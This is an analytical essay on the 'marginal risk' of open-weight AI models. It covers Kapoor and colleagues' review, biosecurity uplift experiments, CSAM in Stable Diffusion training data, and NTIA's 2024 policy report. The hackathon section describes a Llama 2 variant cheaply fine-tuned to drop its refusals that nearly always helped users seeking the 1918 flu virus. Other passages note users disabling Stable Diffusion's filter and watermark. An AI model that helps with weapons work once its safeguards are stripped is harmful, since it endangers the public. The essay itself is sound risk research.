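Five of the studies dealt with fraud, hacking, propaganda and fake nudes. Hazell (2023) looked at spear phishing (scam emails tailored to their targets), and Seger and colleagues (2023) covered malware among many other risks. Musser (2023) estimated how much money language models could save propagandists. Ovadya and Whittlestone (2019) discussed scams that use cloned voices, and Lakatos (2023) examined services that make fake nude images of real people.

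Of the other two studies, *Will releasing the weights of future large language models grant widespread access* (Gopal, Helm-Burger and colleagues, 2023) concerned biological weapons and tested whether a model without safeguards would help people obtain a dangerous virus. *Generative ML and CSAM* (Thiel, Stroebel and Portnoff, 2023) investigated AI-generated child sexual abuse material (CSAM).

The table shows how fully each study covered each step, according to Kapoor and colleagues.

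| Misuse vector | Threat | Existing risk | Existing defenses | Evidence of marginal risk | Ease of defense | Uncertainty and assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spear phishing | Full | Partial | Absent | Absent | Partial | Absent |
| Cybersecurity | Partial | Absent | Partial | Absent | Partial | Absent |
| Disinformation | Full | Partial | Absent | Absent | Partial | Full |
| Biosecurity | Full | Absent | Partial | Absent | Absent | Absent |
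| Voice cloning | Full | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial | Full |
| Non-consensual intimate imagery | Full | Partial | Absent | Partial | Partial | Absent |
| Child sexual abuse material | Full | Full | Full | Full | Full | Full |

Most of the studies described a threat clearly, but four of the seven had no evidence of marginal risk and four did not set out their assumptions. Three did not properly examine existing defenses. Hazell, for instance, did not analyze how many AI-written scams would get past the protections in email services and operating systems. Musser showed that models make propaganda cheaper to write, but did not count the cost of spreading it, such as running fake accounts and keeping them from being caught. Kapoor and colleagues stress that an incomplete study is not necessarily wrong. But it can't establish by itself that open models increase risk. Some of the seven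 never set out to do that, and Kapoor and colleagues did not limit their selection to studies that compared open models with something else. Ovadya and Whittlestone wrote five years before the framework existed.

The review is small, with one study per topic, and the people who chose and graded the studies had also designed the test. It supports their conclusion that there was too little research to determine how much risk open models added, but it does not show that the added risk was small.

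### Finding software flaws

In one of their own assessments, Kapoor and colleagues examined automated vulnerability detection, the use of software to find security flaws in other software. The attackers could range from a lone hacker to a state-backed group.

Attackers already had an advantage, since they need only one flaw while defenders have to worry about all of them. They also had good tools. Fuzzers, which feed a program large numbers of odd inputs to see what makes it crash, long predate language models, and Metasploit, a free kit for security testing, can help automate the search for flaws. But defenders can use the same tools to find and fix flaws first. They also protect systems in layers, so that one flaw doesn't expose everything, and pay outsiders to report flaws.

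Kapoor and colleagues knew of no evidence that criminals had successfully used an open model for this purpose. Sellers on the dark web advertised tools that supposedly could do it, but it was unclear whether these ran on open models.

It was also unclear whether keeping models closed would have helped much. The developer of a closed model can monitor requests, but a criminal looking for a flaw and an engineer hoping to fix it may type the same thing. Kapoor and colleagues gave ChatGPT and Llama 2 some code with a recently reported flaw, and both models identified it. One example is weak evidence of how the two models compare in general, but it shows the problem a monitor would face, because the request looks innocent.

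Defenders could also benefit from language models. Researchers had used them to extend the coverage of OSS-Fuzz, a popular fuzzing tool, and Google had added them to its malware scanner, VirusTotal, to explain what suspicious files do. Kapoor and colleagues expected fast automated analysis to help defenders more than attackers, because defenders can see more of their own systems.

They concluded that the marginal risk was low, and they listed the assumptions behind this verdict:

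- Defenders will continue to have better access than attackers to the best detection tools, including those built on open models.
- Defenders will invest in using these tools.
- The balance between attack and defense will not change dramatically as models improve.

The verdict depends most on the last assumption. Much of the debate was about whether better models would upset the balance, so the verdict can't settle it. The assumption about investment is also doubtful for the many organizations that install security updates late or never. Still, "low" was a reasonable judgment for models like Llama 2. That rating covered only finding flaws, whereas the study that Kapoor and colleagues had graded under cybersecurity was about malware.

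### Digitally altered intimate images

The other assessment covered sexual images that people make by altering pictures of someone without their consent. The makers are typically individuals, or groups on services such as Reddit and Telegram, and their targets include public figures and people they know.

People used Photoshop for this abuse long before open models existed, and face-swapping programs later made it easier. One Telegram bot using such techniques produced more than 100,000 sexualized images of women. Defenses were already weak because the software ran on ordinary computers and had spread widely. Social media platforms could remove the images, and a nonprofit called Stop NCII coordinated removals across several of them.

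Open image models made the problem worse. Someone with a little skill can fine-tune a model on photographs of a particular person and share the result, so that people with no skill can make new images of that person. Developers of closed image generators can block such requests. Stability AI put a filter on Stable Diffusion, but users easily got around it because they had the weights. Kapoor and colleagues cite several incidents in which people used open models to harm others in this way.

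Kapoor and colleagues saw few good defenses. Many of the models run on an iPhone or a MacBook, so stopping their spread was no longer feasible. Action was still possible against the images themselves and against models customized to make them, and they thought both were justified. Legislators had proposed penalties, but such laws are hard to enforce because people can share images anonymously or through encrypted messages. Even if every future model had strong safeguards, people could keep misusing the existing ones. They concluded that open models posed "considerable marginal risk".

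The same five properties of open models apply in both assessments, so they can't explain why the conclusions differ. With intimate images, people had already suffered documented harm, and closed models offered real protection. An image generator also does little to help a woman defend herself after someone has altered her photograph, whereas a language model can help an engineer repair a flaw.

The conclusion about images is based on comparing open models as a group with Photoshop and closed generators. If the baseline were Stable Diffusion alone, one more open image model might add almost no risk.

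### Child abuse material and Stable Diffusion

The only study that Kapoor and colleagues judged complete was a June 2023 joint report by Stanford's Internet Observatory, which studied the abuse of online services, and a child-protection nonprofit. David Thiel, then the observatory's chief technologist, wrote it with Melissa Stroebel and Rebecca Portnoff.

Thiel and colleagues found that people were using open image models, mostly from the Stable Diffusion series, to produce child sexual abuse material. In a sample of online communities devoted to such abuse, less than 1% of the files were photorealistic AI images. Even a small share does damage, because offenders can train a model on pictures of a real victim to generate new ones, and people caught with genuine material can claim it is AI-generated. Moderators and police also have to sort through lifelike fakes to find children who need help.

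The report described several defenses and their weaknesses. Developers could remove known abuse images from their training data or build in watermarks that are hard to remove, but users had already disabled the watermark in Stable Diffusion.

Kapoor and colleagues treat the figure of less than 1% as a measure of the risk without open models. But Thorn, the nonprofit that co-produced the report, dates the figure to June 2023 in *Mitigating the risk of generative AI models creating Child Sexual Abuse Materials* (2024). Stable Diffusion had been public for about ten months by then, so the figure is an early measurement of how people were using open models, not strictly a baseline. The report had other evidence that the models were responsible, so the mistake doesn't clear them, but it shows how hard the second step is to carry out, even in a study with full marks.

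In December 2023, *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models* (Thiel, 2023) reported that the problem began in the training data. Stable Diffusion was trained on LAION-5B, a public dataset of more than 5 billion captioned images. The researchers compared digital fingerprints of these images with databases of known abuse material, without having to view the images, and a Canadian child-protection center confirmed matches where possible. The Stanford Internet Observatory's announcement, *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse*, mentions hundreds of known images. *Exposing the Rotten Reality of AI Training Data* (Hendrix, 2023) reports more than 1,000 verified instances.

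LAION, the nonprofit behind the dataset, then took it down temporarily. Thiel could check the dataset only because it was public. But it was hard to clean up, since no central authority hosts the images and other people may already have built training sets from it.

Thiel wanted to restrict the model as well as the data. According to Fortune (2023), Thiel said that legitimate platforms could stop offering an older version of Stable Diffusion for download. That same month, other Stanford researchers published a brief warning against heavy rules for open models. The two positions don't contradict each other, because the brief treated child abuse images as a special case. But saying that Stanford found open models to be low-risk leaves out some of Stanford's research.

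Withdrawal could have only a limited effect by then. Thorn found in 2024 that models based on Stable Diffusion 1.5, released two years earlier, were still the most popular choice in dark-web communities devoted to child abuse. Photorealistic AI images still made up about 1% of the files, but the photorealistic share of the AI images had risen from about 66% to 82.8%. The IWF (2026), the British hotline that finds and removes such material, still described the AI share as comparatively small but reported a steep rise in volume and severity since 2023.

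### The 1918 influenza hackathon

Biology was the most contested case, because the possible harm is enormous and nobody had good evidence about how much models helped. Gopal and colleagues held a hackathon at MIT with 17 participants, from beginners to graduate students in synthetic biology. Participants had one to three hours to find out how to obtain the virus that caused the 1918 influenza pandemic. The team chose this virus because most people now have some immunity to related strains, so it would probably not spread if released.

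The participants put their questions to two versions of Llama 2 with 70 billion parameters, and could also search the web. One was Meta's own chat model. The other, nicknamed "Spicy", had been fine-tuned by outside developers for about $200 to answer anything. Gopal and colleagues spent about $20 training Spicy further on virology papers, which made little difference to its accuracy.

They told participants to say openly that they wanted to cause mass death. Even Llama 2 would usually refuse such blatant requests, so it was meant to stand in for a future model with near-perfect safeguards. Comparing it with Spicy would show what happens when someone removes those safeguards. Only 11 of the 17 participants followed the instruction closely.

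Meta's version almost always refused, and Spicy nearly always tried to help. No participant gathered all the information needed, though one came very close. The researchers reported that Spicy could lead someone like them, who already knew what to ask and which answers to ignore, through the easiest route in 30 minutes. They concluded that releasing the weights of more capable models in future would spread the ability to obtain pandemic viruses, no matter how good the original safeguards were.

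The hackathon is good evidence that safeguards on open weights are cheap to remove, but it doesn't reliably measure how much the model helped, because no group worked with web search alone. Kapoor and colleagues therefore marked the evidence of marginal risk as absent, and pointed out that the same kind of information is already on the internet.

Gopal and colleagues had expected this objection. They said that the model explains difficult material to nonexperts in one place and helps them judge whether an idea is feasible, and that people are more likely to attempt what looks easy. They did not claim that the model revealed anything secret. Their argument is plausible and at least partly testable. If a model makes the research easier, people who have one should do better than people with only a search engine.

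### The RAND and OpenAI experiments

Two experiments published in January 2024 made that comparison. One, *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024), was a study for the research organization RAND in which 12 teams of three people planned a biological attack. Three teams worked on each of four scenarios. One of the three had only the internet, and the other two each also had one of two unnamed language models. The teams had seven weeks, and each member could work up to 80 hours.

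Experts rated each plan from 1 to 9 for its biology and for its practical side. The overall score was the square root of the product of the two ratings, so a plan that was strong on one side and very weak on the other scored badly. Teams with only the internet averaged 3.52, and teams with a model averaged 3.30. If the models made no difference, a gap at least this large would occur by chance 64% of the time. None of the plans was good enough to work from.

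In the other experiment, OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024), 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students answered questions on five stages of making a biological threat. Half of each group had only the internet, and the other half also had GPT-4. The biologists with GPT-4 used a version that did not refuse dangerous questions. Graders scored the answers out of 10 without knowing who had used a model.

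Access to GPT-4 raised the average accuracy score by 0.88 points for the biologists and 0.25 for the students. OpenAI called this "at most a mild uplift" and reported that it was not statistically significant.

### Why "no significant uplift" is not "no uplift"

A difference is statistically significant if it is larger than chance would usually produce. When a small experiment finds no significant difference, the true effect may be zero, or the experiment may have been too small to detect it. In the scores published by Mouton and colleagues, teams with a model averaged 0.22 points lower than internet-only teams. The standard error was about 0.46, which for so few teams gives a 95% interval of roughly −1.2 to +0.8. The models may have made the plans a good deal worse, or they may have improved them by 0.8 points, more than a fifth of the internet-only average.

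Mouton and colleagues estimated that they could have detected a difference of about 1 point, and that detecting one of 0.22 would take ten times as many teams. That would mean 120 teams and up to 28,800 hours of work. They wrote that their results "do not and could not disprove the existence of risk".

The choice of people also mattered more than the models did. Three extra teams all had access to a model. Two of them had little experience of either biology or language models, and they came last and third from last among all 15 teams. The other team, made up of experts at getting around safeguards, got the highest score, 5.24. Its success seems to have come from reading scientific papers carefully, but it had also skipped a review that lowered the other teams' scores by more than half a point on average. Differences this large between teams would make a modest effect from the models easy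 to miss.

OpenAI had more participants, but only 25 in each half of each group. A comparison of that size has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 0.7 standard deviations, and a lower chance of detecting a smaller one. A standard deviation is the typical spread of individual scores. OpenAI also made the test stricter because it was making many comparisons. If a researcher runs 20 tests of things that have no effect, one will probably look significant by chance at the usual 5% threshold. The standard correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, so ten tests would reduce it to 0.5%.

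In a footnote, OpenAI says that the difference would have been significant if it had tested only total accuracy. Walsh (2024) reports in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that critics objected to the correction for this reason. The correction is standard and helps researchers avoid reporting effects that aren't there. But, as OpenAI pointed out, missing a real effect is the worse mistake in a study meant to give early warning of a biological threat.

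The two experiments also provide little evidence about open models in particular. Mouton and colleagues did not test fine-tuned models or models without safeguards, and some of their teams complained about the model's refusals and went back to Google. The biologists in OpenAI's study used a model that didn't refuse, which is closer to using one with its safeguards removed, and their scores improved the most. They were also the more expert group, so the effect of their training can't be separated from the effect of having no refusals.

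Kapoor and colleagues say in a footnote that both experiments found that language models do "not significantly increase access" to the information needed for an attack. This is accurate if "significantly" is meant statistically, but many readers would take it to mean that the models hardly helped. Kapoor and colleagues had insisted that gaps in the seven studies did not make those studies wrong, and the same caution applies to reassuring results from small experiments.

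More importantly, they say in that footnote that information may not be the main obstacle. OpenAI found detailed instructions online more easily than it had expected, yet biological attacks are very rare. Mouton and colleagues counted 36 among 209,706 terrorist attacks recorded over 50 years, with a median death toll of zero. Laboratory work is probably the harder part, and neither experiment tested whether a model helps with it. The results on information also applied only to 2023 models. In a later, larger test, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, beginners with language models were about four times as accurate as beginners with only the internet.

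## How marginal risk entered US policy in 2023 and 2024

In July 2024 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the US Commerce Department, advised against restricting open-weight models for the time being. Its report, *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights*, assessed these models by their marginal risk and quoted the definition that Kapoor, Bommasani and their co-authors had published in a paper five months earlier. Many groups had urged NTIA to take this approach, including some whose staff had helped write that paper.

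### The workshop and the coalition

Kapoor and colleagues trace their paper to the workshop that Princeton and Stanford held in September 2023. Eight of the 13 speakers that Stanford HAI lists became co-authors. One was Joelle Pineau, a vice president for AI research at Meta, who gave the keynote. The other seven were Peter Cihon of GitHub, Yacine Jernite of Hugging Face, Stella Biderman of EleutherAI, Stefano Maffulli of the Open Source Initiative, Rumman Chowdhury of Humane Intelligence, Peter Henderson of Princeton and Daniel Ho of Stanford.

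Several speakers favored some regulation. Cihon suggested that the EU require every open developer to assess risks and document its model, with further duties above a threshold. Ho wanted a system for reporting harmful incidents and measures to encourage audits. William Isaac of Google DeepMind, who did not co-write the paper, warned that releasing highly capable systems to the public has downsides.

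Most of the outside organizations had something to lose if the government restricted the release of model weights. Meta had released Llama 2, Hugging Face hosts models, GitHub hosts related code, and EleutherAI trains its own models. The Open Source Initiative promotes open software. Victor Storchan, another co-author, worked at Mozilla AI, whose parent organization campaigns for openness.

University researchers led the work, and it found that open image models posed considerable added risk, a conclusion a trade group would be unlikely to reach. But the authors also recommended that research on the risks of open models stay "appropriately independent" of developers' interests, and their own paper does not clearly meet that standard because one of them was a Meta vice president.

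Members of the coalition could also choose which findings to emphasize. The Open Source Initiative's *New risk assessment framework offers clarity for open AI models*, written by one of the co-authors, said that the marginal risk was low in some cases but did not mention the finding about intimate images.

### The executive order and the joint statement

On October 30, 2023, President Joe Biden signed an executive order on AI. One clause required the Commerce Department to consult the public about powerful models with widely available weights, then report to the president on their risks and benefits and recommend a policy.

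The clause covered "dual-use foundation models", which the order defined as models with at least tens of billions of parameters that perform well, or could easily be modified to perform well, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. The order gave three examples: helping non-experts make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, automating powerful cyberattacks, and evading human control through deception. A model met the definition even if its developer had added safeguards.

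At about the same time, Mozilla began collecting signatures for its *Joint Statement on AI Safety and Openness*, which more than 1,800 people have signed. They include Yann LeCun of Meta, three people from the French AI company Mistral, the digital ministers of France and Taiwan, and nine of the 25 people who later wrote the marginal-risk paper. The signers accept that people can abuse open models, but they argue that the same is true of proprietary technology and that public scrutiny makes technology safer.

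The signers go further than the paper. They compare open technology with closed technology, as the framework requires, but they draw a general conclusion without measurements, whereas the paper's conclusion varied with the kind of misuse. Still, more than a third of the paper's authors had taken a public position on openness outside the paper.

### A paper timed to an inquiry

In February 2024 NTIA published a request for comment with more than 50 questions. NTIA quoted its head, Alan Davidson, as saying that open models could spread innovation by making powerful tools accessible, but "that same accessibility also poses serious risks".

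NTIA's request cited the Stanford group's policy brief from December. The group's paper came out the week after the request, on February 27. In their announcement, Kapoor and colleagues linked the paper to the request, noting that responses to NTIA would inform its report and so influence US policy.

The announcement is more combative than the paper. It presents the 1918 influenza hackathon as an example of the danger of ignoring the baseline, and describes the main recommendation of Gopal and colleagues as "to essentially ban open foundation models". In the narrower passage quoted in support, Gopal and colleagues wanted to stop weights from spreading in order to prevent mass harm from "highly capable" AI in the future. But the announcement also cautions, as officials needed to hear, that low marginal risk today does not prove that risks won't appear later.

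Bommasani and others then sent NTIA their own comment. They urged the agency to consider marginal risk and repeated the paper's argument that open weights help research and, to a limited extent, competition.

In March 2024, Mozilla and the Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil liberties group, published a joint letter urging "great caution" over whether and how to regulate the publication of open models (Mozilla, 2024). NTIA received 332 comments in all.

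### What the commenters asked for

NTIA writes that commenters generally agreed on a marginal-risk approach, and cites 17 submissions as examples. Five of these were connected to one another. One came from Bommasani's group, three came from Meta, GitHub and Mozilla, which all had connections to the paper's co-authors, and one came from Microsoft, which owns GitHub. The other 12 included submissions from business associations, consumer advocates and the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, so the idea had support well beyond the coalition.

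Groups that used the term disagreed about policy. Databricks, a software company, wrote that the benefits of open models substantially outweighed the marginal risks and that developers should be free to publish weights "even at the frontier level". The Johns Hopkins center cited Kapoor and colleagues approvingly but wanted the government to prepare export controls on models with dangerous biological abilities, in case the controls became relevant. It gave the example of Evo, an open model trained on DNA. Less than a month after Evo's release, someone had fine-tuned it on data about a class of viruses that infect humans. The center argued that even if a developer leaves a dangerous ability out of a model, others can add it once they have the weights.

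The more restrictive submissions that NTIA quotes mostly asked for controlled access:

- The Transformative Futures Institute wanted developers to offer models through APIs, so that they could block misuse and keep testing for safety.
- Anthony Barrett, a risk researcher, wanted developers to begin with controlled access and publish weights only after enough time had passed without substantial harm. Liang and colleagues had proposed much the same in 2022.
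- The research organization RAND wrote that controlled access could provide many of the benefits of open weights with less of the risk.
- OpenAI reported that it and Microsoft had caught state-backed hackers using its models and disrupted their work. It could not have done so, it said, if the hackers had been running the models on their own machines.

NTIA replied to OpenAI that these hackers had used closed models, which suggests that adversaries may do so even when open ones are available. This is a reasonable point about the hackers' preferences, but it doesn't answer OpenAI's argument. OpenAI could act only because the hackers were using its service, and if closed developers keep disrupting them, the hackers have a reason to switch to open models.

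### Three baselines at once

NTIA defines marginal risks and benefits as those that open weights add "compared to those that come from non-open foundation models" or from other technologies. In practice, it counts a risk as marginal only if the risk meets three conditions.

First, the risk must be greater with open weights than with closed ones. Second, it must be greater than the risk from technologies outside the order's definition, such as search engines and AI models with fewer than 10 billion parameters. Third, it must come from future models and exceed the risk from weights that people can already download. NTIA says it included the third condition because restrictions work best on models that have not yet been released, and it considers the condition most relevant to government decisions about whether to restrict weights.

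Kapoor and colleagues let analysts choose a baseline to suit the question. NTIA adopted the strictest version of the test by combining three baselines. In the invented example of criminals' attacks, only the half attack a year that the new model adds would count, so each release in a series could add another half attack without failing the test. NTIA saw part of this problem and warned that the existence of unsafe systems does not make it wise to release another that is equally unsafe, but it offered no procedure for tracking the total.

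NTIA also applied the test to benefits, which the paper had not done. If a closed model helps a hospital as much as an open one, that help is not a marginal benefit of openness. This makes the comparison fairer, but NTIA concluded that models were changing too fast to determine whether the marginal risks or benefits were larger.

NTIA did not apply its own conditions consistently. Its firmest finding of added risk concerns sexual images of children and non-consenting adults, but the evidence comes largely from models like Stable Diffusion 1.5, which has 860 million parameters and was already public. Read literally, the second and third conditions exclude this evidence. The definition was written around large language models and left out the best-documented harm. NTIA acknowledged that it was extrapolating from models outside its scope, and that restricting only the large models would not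 stop this abuse.

### Where NTIA and the paper agreed

NTIA cites the paper on many points, but it did not simply repeat the verdicts.

| Subject | Kapoor and colleagues | NTIA |
|---|---|---|
| Sexual images made without consent | Considerable marginal risk | More risk than from closed models or older technology |
| Cyberattacks | Low marginal risk for finding software flaws | Unclear, and probably different for each kind of attack |
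| Biological weapons | Existing study had no evidence of marginal risk | No current model helps more than the internet, but future ones may |
| AI systems escaping human control | Set aside as speculative | Set aside as too early to discuss in depth |
| Use by rival governments | Not one of the seven kinds of misuse reviewed | Could aid their military research, to an unknown extent |

NTIA was more cautious about cyberattacks than the paper was. It drew on a British government assessment to suggest that the largest near-term effect might be on phishing and other ways of tricking people, which the paper's assessment of software flaws had not covered.

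NTIA was less careful about biology. It states flatly that no current model offers "uplift on these tasks" relative to information on the internet. The experiment by Mouton and colleagues, which NTIA cites repeatedly here, was too small to establish that, as they had acknowledged. NTIA also writes in the same discussion that the comparison between open models and other sources "remains unclear", which fits the evidence better.

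The NTIA report's section on rival governments draws little on the Stanford and Princeton work. Officials worried that China and others could build on American model weights and so get around US limits on chip exports. They also thought the availability of American open models would make other countries less likely to adopt models from US rivals. NTIA could not say which effect would be larger.

### Why NTIA chose monitoring

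NTIA considered three policies: restricting weights, monitoring the risks while preparing to act, and either leaving open models alone or promoting them. It chose monitoring because the evidence was not enough to show either that restrictions were justified or that they never would be.

NTIA gave several reasons for not restricting model weights in the meantime. A ban would make it harder for outside researchers to study the models and gather the missing evidence. It could also slow safety research, push investment abroad, and achieve little if other countries allowed the same releases. Some commenters had argued that the First Amendment protects the publication of weights. NTIA also expected other measures, such as stronger email filters or controls on dangerous materials, to work better against many harms.

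NTIA recognized that proof of danger might arrive only after someone had released a dangerous model. To address this, it proposed watching closed models, because open ones tend to reach the same abilities later. It called this interval the "policymaking runway". Most commenters who estimated its length said six months to a year and a half, while Meta said that nobody could give a general figure. Within that time, the government would have to notice a dangerous ability in a closed model, agree on a response and put it into force.

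NTIA wrote that the government lacked the capacity to monitor many of these risks and respond effectively. It wanted agencies to hire specialists, test closed models and, where they had the authority, require audits. It also left open whether existing law would allow restrictions, mentioning export controls and new legislation as possibilities. The decision to wait was therefore sound only if the government was willing to pay for the monitoring and settle the legal questions before it needed to act.

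NTIA's publicity was more favorable to open models than its report. NTIA (2024) described the recommendations as "embracing openness" in its press release, and NTIA (2024) said in a fact sheet issued the same day that they supported making the key components of powerful models widely available. In the report, NTIA supported developers who want to publish weights "at this time" but made no promise about later models.

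Lawmakers in the EU and California were writing binding rules. The EU's AI Act, in force from August 2024, exempts developers of freely licensed open models from some documentation duties unless a model poses systemic risk. California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required developers of the most expensive models to guard against catastrophic harm whether or not they released the weights. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024.

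### The proposed thresholds

NTIA wanted officials to list specific risks, choose one or more warning signs for each risk, set a threshold for each sign, and choose a set of possible responses. It set no numerical limit itself. It said officials should consider intervening once the marginal risks "substantially outweigh" the marginal benefit, and that restricting access to models would need "significant evidence of risk".

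NTIA advised against relying on size alone. Meta's Llama 3 8B beat the older Llama 2 70B on several tests, but only the older model was large enough to meet the executive order's definition. NTIA listed ten factors to consider, including training data, computing power, measured abilities and number of users.

An appendix shows how a threshold might work for weapons. Officials would ask how much education people need to make a weapon with a model's help, and how easily they can get the materials. The two answers determine which cell of this grid applies. In the grid, "models" means restricting certain classes of open weights and access to closed models, "materials" means restricting the ingredients, "fine-tuning" means security controls on fine-tuning closed models through an API, and "any" means any of the three.

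| Source of materials | Average person | Bachelor's degree or hobbyist | Master's degree | Doctorate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local store or internet search | Any | Any | Any | Materials or fine-tuning |
| Specialty supplier, no legal restrictions | Any | Any | Models or materials | Materials |
| Specialty supplier, light regulation | Any | Any | Models or materials | No action |
| Specialty supplier, heavy regulation | Models | Models | No action | No action |

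If a weapon needs heavily regulated ingredients, for example, officials would consider restricting models only when someone with a bachelor's degree or less could make it with a model's help.

NTIA presents the grid as an illustration and leaves the real thresholds to specialists. The grid is its most concrete proposal, but it makes little use of marginal risk. It depends on how much skill a person needs when using a model, not on how much the model has lowered that requirement. Experts would consider the model's added help when collecting evidence, but two weapons could fall in the same cell even if a model had made one much easier to build and the other barely easier. The grid also doesn't distinguish open models from closed ones, since the "models" response applies to both.

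### How much the researchers changed

NTIA quotes the paper's definition of marginal risk in its discussion of harms to society and cites the paper's finding on intimate images. It also adopts several of the paper's qualifications about benefits, including that open developers see less of how people use their models. On disinformation, it cites an earlier essay by Kapoor and Narayanan, which argues that the cost of writing false stories is not the main obstacle to spreading them.

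Citations show what officials read, but NTIA had other reasons to reach the same conclusion. It described its approach as continuing a longstanding US policy of favoring wide access to digital technology, and cited the Clinton administration's 1997 preference for letting the internet industry regulate itself. Large companies and business associations had urged restraint. Federal Trade Commission staff had published a favorable account of open weights three weeks before the report came out. Comparing a release with what people already have was also not new, since OpenAI had done so with GPT-2 in 2019.

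The researchers probably influenced the question NTIA asked more than the answer it reached. NTIA accepted that open weights could plausibly make dangers to public safety worse, but it asked how much harm they would add to what people could already do, and found that nobody knew. Kapoor, Bommasani and their co-authors had given that question a name and a method just as officials were looking for one. If NTIA had asked only whether a model could help someone do harm, it would have had a stronger case for restrictions. Even then, given the other pressures on the agency, it seems unlikely that it would have recommended them, though only its drafts or its staff could settle that.

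## Objections from researchers who favor restricting release

NTIA decided against restrictions largely because nobody knew how much harm open weights would enable beyond what people could already do. Several researchers object to that reasoning, and some reject the idea of marginal risk altogether. They argue that waiting for evidence is dangerous when nobody can reverse a release, and that comparing each model with the last one hides the growth in total risk. They also question using web search as a baseline, focusing on known kinds of misuse, and leaving out AI systems that escape human control.

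### What the critics want

Most of these critics value open models. In *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*, Seger, Dreksler and colleagues (2023) wrote that open release had so far brought substantial net benefits for most software and AI. Seger and many of the co-authors worked at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research nonprofit. They expected some future models to be too risky to release openly, "at least initially", and wanted governments to enforce safety measures through licensing, liability or fines when the stakes were high enough. They were writing about models that often match or beat people across a broad range of mental tasks. Several open-weight models now arguably fit that description, so it does little to help decide which models to restrict.

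The Partnership on AI, a coalition of companies and nonprofits, advised against open release of the most capable models, as Stanford HAI noted in its 2023 brief. Gopal and colleagues also wanted to stop the weights of highly capable models from spreading.

Others want release conditions that tighten as models improve. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, propose tiers of release, and suggest that developers might one day give some weights only to verified users for approved purposes. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) similarly proposes that a rigorous risk assessment determine how open a release can be. According to Semafor, Anthropic's chief executive wrote in 2026 that open models "potentially present a higher risk", but suggested safety tests for all powerful models, open or closed.

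Stephen Casper, who studies AI safeguards at MIT, holds views close to those of the defenders of openness. In *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models*, he writes that it is hard to overstate how much these models help by spreading power and enabling safety research, and he asks for better safeguards, tests and reporting. He and his co-authors write in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that a good future will involve a balance of open-weight and proprietary models.

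The AI researcher David Krueger argues in *marginal risk is bs* that developers should agree not to build any AI system that poses an unacceptable risk, whether or not they publish its weights. He rejects the marginal-risk framework's comparison, whereas people who want tiers could use the framework to decide which tier a model belongs in.

### Waiting for evidence when nobody can reverse a release

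Seger and colleagues point out that developers cannot undo an open release, and that people who exploit a flaw have reason to keep using the uncorrected version. Testing before release helps less than it does with a closed model, because later fine-tuning can change the model's behavior in ways the developer could not have tested.

Suppose an open model and a closed model have the same fault, which does the same amount of harm every month. The closed model's developer notices after one month and withdraws the model, but people keep using copies of the open one for five years. The open release does 60 times as much harm, so its developer has reason to take a fault seriously even if it is only one-sixtieth as likely.

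The ratio of 60 is probably too high, because other models keep improving. If a rival would publish an equally capable open model six months later, this release makes a difference for only those six months, and the ratio falls to 6. Even then, the open developer has more reason for caution than the closed one.

*Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier*, a 2025 guest commentary in AI Frontiers, puts the burden of proof on those who want restrictions. It argues that governments should permit powerful open models by default and restrict them only when they pose an unacceptable risk that nobody can reduce by cheaper means. It also argues that regulators should consider how confident they are in a risk estimate, as well as how likely and severe the harm would be. The commentary contends that people would not accept restrictions on speech, groceries or electricity without specific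 evidence of harm, and that AI deserves the same treatment.

Precaution also has drawbacks. If open models must stay behind the frontier, hospitals, small companies and public agencies will have to rent the best models from a few firms and won't be able to inspect or adapt them. AI Frontiers calls this "digital feudalism". It counts more than 330,000 adapted versions of models from Mistral, Meta and Alibaba, which is evidence that many people adapt open models when they can.

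The argument about concentrated power is partly right, but open weights may not spread power at every level of the industry. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist in Montreal, led the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), a review of the evidence by a large international group of experts. They thought open release was more likely to increase competition among companies that build applications than among those that train models. A popular open model can become an industry standard, and the company that published it can then use outsiders' improvements in its own products for free.

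The AI Frontiers commentary is less convincing on confidence. Low confidence is a reason to wait if waiting would bring better evidence and nobody can reverse a release. That reason weakens when delay has serious drawbacks, and it disappears if nobody uses the time to gather evidence. The commentary also asserts that the best models gave bad actors only "negligible advantages" in August 2025. The later experiment, in which language models greatly improved beginners' accuracy on biology tasks, casts some doubt on that claim, although answering biology questions is still far from carrying out an attack.

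The two sides disagree less about testing than their rhetoric suggests. The commentary concedes that open models are easier to misuse and may be impossible to withdraw, and it accepts that governments could require outside evaluations and a documented decision before a frontier model is released. In the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, Bengio's group likewise wrote that developers should not release open weights without first evaluating the risks, including what people could do by fine-tuning the model.

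The two sides still disagree about what a developer should do when the tests are inconclusive. Seger and colleagues would start with limited access and widen it later. This is persuasive for a model near the frontier whose abilities nobody has measured well, but much less so for one that trails several models people can already download. Delaying that model's release would deprive users of some benefit and prevent very little harm.

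### How ten small steps become a large one

Suppose a regulator permits any release that raises the risk of some crime by no more than 10% over its level at the time. If ten developers release models in turn, and each model raises the risk by 5%, the regulator permits every release. But the increases multiply, so the risk rises by about 63% in total (1.05¹⁰ ≈ 1.63).

| Release | Increase over the level just before it | Increase over the original level |
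|---|---|---|
| 1st | 5% | 5% |
| 2nd | 5% | 10.25% |
| 5th | 5% | 28% |
| 10th | 5% | 63% |

A fixed baseline removes the problem. If the regulator compares every release with the original level, the second release breaches the limit, and the total stays at 5%. With a moving baseline, developers can also avoid the limit by taking smaller steps, as Krueger points out. A developer whose next model would add 12% could publish a halfway version first, and each step would then add about 5.8%. Limiting each developer's rate of increase would not be enough either, because the increases from several developers accumulate. In Krueger's example, ten companies each add 1% a month, which would more than triple the risk within a year.

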